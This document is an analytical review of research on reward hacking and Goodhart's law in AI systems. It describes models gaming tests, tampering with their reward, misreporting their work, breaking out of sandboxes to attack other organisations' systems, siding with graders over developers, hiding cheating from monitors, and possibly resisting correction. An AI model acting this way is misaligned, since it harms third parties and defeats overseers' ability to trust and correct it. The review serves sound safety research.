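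*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, summarizes an earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, on the wider effects of such cheating. Models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback as a second evaluator removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

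In a larger experiment from August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 production environments that the company knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous advice if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. Several of Anthropic's released models went through the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no sabotage of safety research, so the wider misbehavior may depend on the details of training.

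Qi and colleagues consider their setup a plausible stand-in for a training run without the company's efforts to prevent cheating. But even a careless run would probably include many sound environments, so the experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure to environments that allow cheating. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious about reward hacking in general and rates the evidence "weakly plausible", based on two earlier studies. In one, by Denison and colleagues (2024), models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward in less than 1 percent of cases. According to the review, this training was artificial. That criticism applies less to Qi and colleagues' experiment, which used real production environments, although they were hand-picked.

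### Loopholes in regulations

Regulations, like automatic tests, reward or penalize measurable outcomes and may miss the purpose behind them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes plans under a set of rules and a simulator scores the results. Thirty-two of the settings reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. The model received the rules and the scoring criteria, but no instruction to look for loopholes. After each round of training, new rules closed every loophole the model had used successfully.

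A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection, with the same number of plans and no training, found 54 percent. In 20 settings that place similar rules in invented worlds, best-of-n found 61 percent and reinforcement learning found 52 percent. The starting model could therefore already find most of these loopholes without training. Four other trained models found 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes.

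In five settings, training continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often kept an old exploit while following the wording of the new rules more closely. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A KL limit also changed little. In three high-stakes settings, the most effective defense lowered the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent by making the model's plans less varied.

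Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage. Their simulator measures U, which is how well a plan scores under the rules. They did not measure how far each plan defeated the regulation's purpose, so the early plateau in scores doesn't show that the loss in V levels off.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rates of reward hacking vary enormously. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models exploit shortcuts in tasks that involve tools. Rogero collects other figures from the independent evaluator METR, the coding-tool company Cursor and the research group Transluce:

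| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Exploits by different models | 0% to 13.9% |
| METR | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat on an early set of coding tasks | About 80% |
| Cursor | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions with severe misreporting or weakening of review | Nearly 2% |

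These rates have different denominators, and the tasks offered different opportunities to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates and does not infer a general effect of scale from them.

Comparisons within a single study also give mixed results. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and the same pattern appeared on another benchmark, except among Claude models. In METR's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any earlier public model. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

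Other results show the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well an agent's software does on visible and hidden tests. The gap shrinks as models become more capable, though it never reaches zero. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5 percent of the tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o solved 79.5 percent and used one 0.9 percent of the time. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorts older studies of reward hacking and overoptimization by their trend with scale and finds some in every category.

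Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models from different companies in text games, and for most of them the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 60 percent, it cheats on 20 percent of all tasks. A better model that can solve 90 percent cheats on 5 percent. But if people then give the better model harder tasks and it can solve only 60 percent of them, the rate returns to 20 percent. A fixed benchmark would show cheating falling with capability even if users saw no change.

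The training method also seems to matter. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, a sibling model that differs in having had much more reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. One pair of models can't establish a general effect, but the difference is hard to attribute to size.

### What reduces cheating

Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR's tests from 2025, as Rogero reports them, a model cheated 80 percent of the time whether or not the prompt told it not to, and 95 percent of the time when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. Newer models respond better. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an instruction against hacking lowered the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 percent. The rate for the older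 Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 45 to 37.5 percent.

Repairing the environment removes the reward for cheating, and most researchers agree that it helps. But developers can't find every flaw, and Rogero describes agents that looked for another way to cheat after people blocked the first. Anthropic found that adding training environments designed to teach good behavior also substantially reduced reward hacking. However, it expects the problem to get harder as models advance, and it repeated this in its later assessment of security incidents.

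"Inoculation prompting" tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model then learns to cheat with permission, which seems to keep the cheating from leading to other kinds of misbehavior. Rogero calls this one of the more successful methods, though it has gaps and researchers don't fully understand why it works. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest to a monitor is riskier, because the monitor's verdict becomes another proxy. The model may keep cheating but stop showing it in its written reasoning.

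### Is the trained model an adversary?

An adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goal W. One sign of such an agent is that it behaves differently under different evaluators.

Wen and colleagues didn't test for this. Training favored convincing answers, which is enough to explain their result without any goal of misleading people. The model that Qi and colleagues trained comes much closer to an adversary. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving. OpenAI calls this "reward-seeking", meaning that a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Rogero cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the model increasingly favored the grader over people's instructions as training progressed.

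In these cases the model's goal W is the score, and the developers gave it that goal by rewarding high scores. This is closer to a cobra effect than to Campbell's law, in which the agent has aims that nobody rewarded. Qi and colleagues found no self-preservation and no attempt to gain reward beyond the current task, so although their model is adversarial in the strict sense, it isn't a case of deceptive alignment, in which a system protects a lasting goal by behaving well in training.

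We can't tell from most published hacking rates which kind of failure occurred. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of exploits, but the models often described their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In the regulation experiment, the adversary is arguably the model together with its continued training. A frozen model that received the new rules after each round found only 43 percent of the historical loopholes, compared with 61 percent for the model that kept training.

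### How large the losses can get

Cheating that only fakes a result is like the ten-hour worker's harmless gaming, so the direct loss can't exceed the value of the work left undone. But when a model cheats by acting on other systems, the loss has no such limit, because the damage has little to do with the value of the test. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

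A falling rate of cheating therefore doesn't imply a falling loss. A model that cheats on 10 percent of tasks and loses 1 point each time loses 0.1 points per task on average, while one that cheats on 1 percent and loses 100 points each time loses 1 point per task. Rogero reports that exploits have progressed from simple tricks in games to coordinated attacks. But the models, their tasks and their access to other systems all changed over that period, so the history doesn't show how the loss grows with optimization pressure alone. These studies show that an assumption behind the curves of Gao and colleagues no longer holds for models that can manipulate their tests, but none of them plots V against KL divergence for such a model.

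Until someone measures that relationship, the most dependable limit on the loss is which systems the model can access, and developers can be wrong about that access too. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security evaluations. Each time, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

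## The argument from proxy failure to AI catastrophe

Many people who fear that advanced AI will end in disaster reason from Goodhart's law. Their argument has four premises:

1. Any objective that people can give an AI is an imperfect proxy for what they want.
2. A capable AI will optimize its objective hard.
3. Hard optimization magnifies the imperfection without limit.
4. The result is a catastrophe for humanity.

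The words "without limit" claim more than the argument needs. If people have only so much to lose, their loss is bounded, but losing everything is still a catastrophe.

### The proponents' case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse in *Goodhart's Curse*. He argues that a powerful AI that optimizes U, a proxy for our true values V, will in effect seek out places where U exceeds V. This requires no malice, because very high values of U are unusually likely to overstate V. A more powerful AI searches more options and so finds smaller flaws in U.

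Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* supports the premise about catastrophe. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals in detail. In one of his examples, an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent moment forever.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that training is a source of error even if the objective is perfect. It argues that a trained model doesn't actually optimize its training objective, because a network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available solution. It calls the common belief to the contrary the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption." The paper then argues that strong optimization favors systems that stay in operation, gain resources and resist correction,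 because doing so helps with almost any goal. It expects this to end in an irreversible loss of control, and it calls for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the network can represent.

People also introduce errors when they say what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a manager may praise long hours because they usually lead to good work, and a system that learns from the praise may pursue long hours for their own sake.

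These arguments make a good case that every objective is imperfect, but they don't show how imperfect. The point about training also partly undermines the premise that AI will optimize hard. A model that falls short of its objective isn't fully optimizing it, and early stopping, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends, deliberately leaves one of the three training errors in place.

### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

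In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained systems do not generally seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about the trash and the bin at the time, so training strengthens its habits of handling trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner added that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans mostly want other things.

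According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since moved some way toward his critics. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, so this further training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still expects that ordinary training won't produce a system that primarily seeks the reward signal.

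Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, the documents stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training:

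| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on when the choice was a harmless one about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the choice was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, their preferences changed much less.

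This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without trying to control the reward signal, and the test doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake. But even if Turner's objection is correct, it only replaces one proxy with another. For example, a robot that cares about putting trash in bins might tip the bins over to have more trash to put away.

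Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems will pursue anything so single-mindedly. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees but doesn't acquire resources to pay for the heating. Grace thinks many useful systems could also promote an outcome without searching for unusual new ways to achieve it. If strong optimizers are hard to use without causing damage, customers have a reason to prefer weaker ones. She concedes that the market may still favor stronger optimizers than society should want, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customers.

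She also argues that only long-term goals give a system a reason to take over the world. A player who cares mainly about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources. However, a short-term goal doesn't make a system harmless. Anthropic's reward-seeking model made no attempt to gain reward beyond its current task, but it attacked other organizations' systems in simulations.

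### When optimization makes things worse

*Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which an AI chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the AI's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. If the AI takes the action with the highest estimate, it will choose one worth −20 about 90 percent of the time. Its average result is about −17, compared with −5 for a random choice.

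A comment under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that the optimizer's curse doesn't have this effect. If some choices are better than others, an optimizer will get less than it expected but still do better on average than someone who doesn't optimize. That is correct if the noise in the estimates is independent of the choices' quality. In Yudkowsky's example, optimizing does harm because the bad actions also have the noisiest estimates, and the outcome can't be worse than −20. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and that selection works well when proxy and goal are jointly normal.

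The mathematical results on bounded and unbounded losses supply many of these conditions, and they bear on different premises:

| Result | Premise | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the goal never leave average V below that of a random option | Unlimited growth | Contradicts it, unless a random option is itself terrible |
| Errors tied to the goal can lower V forever if V has no minimum | Unlimited growth | Supports it for some proxies |
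| A proxy that omits something valuable can drive it to its minimum | Catastrophe | Supports it if the minimum is low enough |
| If all errors lie within a range of width R, the choice is at most R worse than the best | Catastrophe | Contradicts it if R is small |
| A cap on how much likelier any option may become also caps the expected harm | Hard optimization | Offers a way to prevent it, at some cost in performance |
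| A harmful action or a hostile agent can do as much damage as its access allows | Catastrophe | Makes it depend on what the system can reach |

None of these results shows unlimited growth for proxies in general. An argument for catastrophe must therefore either show that real errors are of a harmful kind or not rely on unlimited growth.

### A catastrophe that needs no unlimited loss

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward V always lies between −1 and 1. Before the agent learns about its environment, a designer gives it a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

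They define catastrophe by two reference points. The "contemporary value" is the best expected V from a policy chosen without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will fall over and do neither good nor harm. The "primordial value" is the best expected V from a fully informed agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such an objective would rearrange the world arbitrarily. They expect the primordial value to be near zero and the contemporary value to be much higher. They call a result catastrophic if V falls below a chosen threshold between the two, so a result slightly below the contemporary value need not be catastrophic.

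In this setting, even errors independent of the goal can be disastrous. They can make selection no better than choosing at random among the futures a superintelligence could bring about, most of which are much worse than the present.

The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain. Let s be the safety threshold and b the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. For each outcome, take the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and let a be the highest of these probabilities. If the agent's expected V is at least s, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the goal:

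(1/a) · [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a reflects how many safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since most will turn out to be unattainable.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a million is attainable. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an attainable outcome. To get an even chance of a safe result, the designer must put about 693,000 safe outcomes at the top of the ranking. At roughly 10 bits each, this takes about 7 million bits. The theorem's minimum for s = 0.5 and b = 0.001 is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

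Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far harder. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could patch either loophole after noticing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to exclude in advance. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes.

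### What the theorem assumes

The terabyte estimate mistakenly counts the bits needed to describe an outcome rather than those needed to identify a safe one. In the theorem, the number of bits needed per outcome grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. It is about 4 bits if b is one in a thousand and 19 bits if b is one in a trillion. It would reach a terabyte only if b had nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

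The factor 1/a can easily become astronomical, but this is partly artificial. If an outcome includes the results of 100 coin flips that nobody can influence, no agent can bring it about with a probability above 1 in 10³⁰. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so two futures that differ in only one coin flip are no more alike in value than any other two. In reality, a designer who likes one will almost certainly like the other.

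Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. The factor then depends on how often the agent can reach at least one member of a group. They argue that the agent can do this no more often than it can reach a single outcome, but they assume that the environment is deterministic and that all members of a group can be reached in the same circumstances. If a capable agent can nearly always reach at least one member of some large group, the minimum falls to a few bits. The theorem therefore leaves open whether human values divide possible futures into broad, reachable groups or countless tiny ones.

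Both theorems assume that whether a condition is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. This seems too pessimistic, because people formed their preferences in a world they could live in, and many familiar conditions are both attainable and valued.

The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance, that it depends only on outcomes, and that the AI system maximizes it fully. A system trained to imitate people doesn't have an objective that depends only on outcomes, and the KL penalty that developers often add makes the objective differ from the reward alone. Developers also usually stop training early and then deploy the model with frozen weights. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome-based objective when people use it, though it might behave as if it were, and they leave its safety as an open problem.

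Their "Goldilocks' law", that weak pressure can make even a poor proxy useful, shows how much the argument for catastrophe depends on full maximization. Its proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the goal plus independent normal noise. Under weak pressure, V rises in proportion to the variance in true value among the starting policies. If two equally likely starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy is a tenth of the goal plus noise, V starts at 0.5 and at first rises by about 0.001 per unit of pressure. But the law shows only that some proxy works at some level of pressure. A designer can't use it to find the right level for the proxy she has, and a proxy whose errors depend on the goal may bring no gain at any level.

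### How close is close enough

Grace also disputes the inference from imperfect values to catastrophe. People differ in their values, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect, so there is a range of acceptable values. If an AI's values fall within that range, the future need not be worse than one shaped by other humans. Grace compares an AI's values leaving out boredom to a drawing of a face leaving out the nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but a network trained on many photographs almost never does.

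The analogy between learning faces and learning human values is weaker than it looks, because an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the image with the highest score. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran such searches on image classifiers and found images that people couldn't recognize but that the networks classified with high confidence. An AI may likewise have learned human values well enough to behave sensibly in ordinary situations but still rank some bizarre future above every good one.

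Grace's argument succeeds if the AI's objective is close to V for every future it can reach, not just on average. Her evidence from generated faces is about typical cases, so it supports only closeness on average.

*On the fragility of values* claims that human values are fairly robust once an objective contains them in full, even if it also contains something else, but fragile while people are trying to define them. One reply points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. An omitted value could also survive if it helps the AI achieve something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem excludes this possibility because omitted attributes in their model only use up resources.

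Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue point by point that existing work already addresses Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They also think current alignment techniques probably won't prevent an existential catastrophe. Even so, Grace is right that the dispute is about quantities. Nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to human values, or how close training brings them.

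### Correcting errors in time

People may not need a safe objective at the start if they can correct a bad one later. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way around their theorem. A designer could give feedback as she watches the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what she wants. Among those who disagree about the danger, they cite Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who wrote the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control".

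Correction works best if the pressure rises gradually. In the earlier example, V = u − u²/20, V peaks at 5 when the score u is 10. If developers raise the score one point at a time and notice the decline only at 13, V has fallen by less than half a point. If one new model takes the score from 8 to 40, V drops from 4.8 to −40 before anyone sees a decline. Developers have caught some problems early enough to fix them with little lost work, as when Anthropic discarded three days of training.

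*Take Goodhart Seriously* replies that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. Correction could still be possible once the harm appears. The investigators in the torcetrapib trial didn't know beforehand that the drug was deadly, but they were counting deaths and could stop the trial. The argument therefore also requires that a capable AI will resist being stopped, which the paper infers from the advantages of staying in operation.

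Yudkowsky describes another way for correction to fail. Suppose developers define human values as whatever human brains most want, in some technical sense. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about what people want. Once it is advanced enough to scan a brain, it concludes that by this definition people want heroin, and it learns nothing more from their protests. The definition was wrong from the start, but the error didn't matter while the AI was still uncertain about what people wanted.

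Developers also have to detect an error before they can correct it. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have seen mostly honest behavior. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. They warn that further training may only teach such a model what graders reward in particular situations, without changing what it is trying to do.
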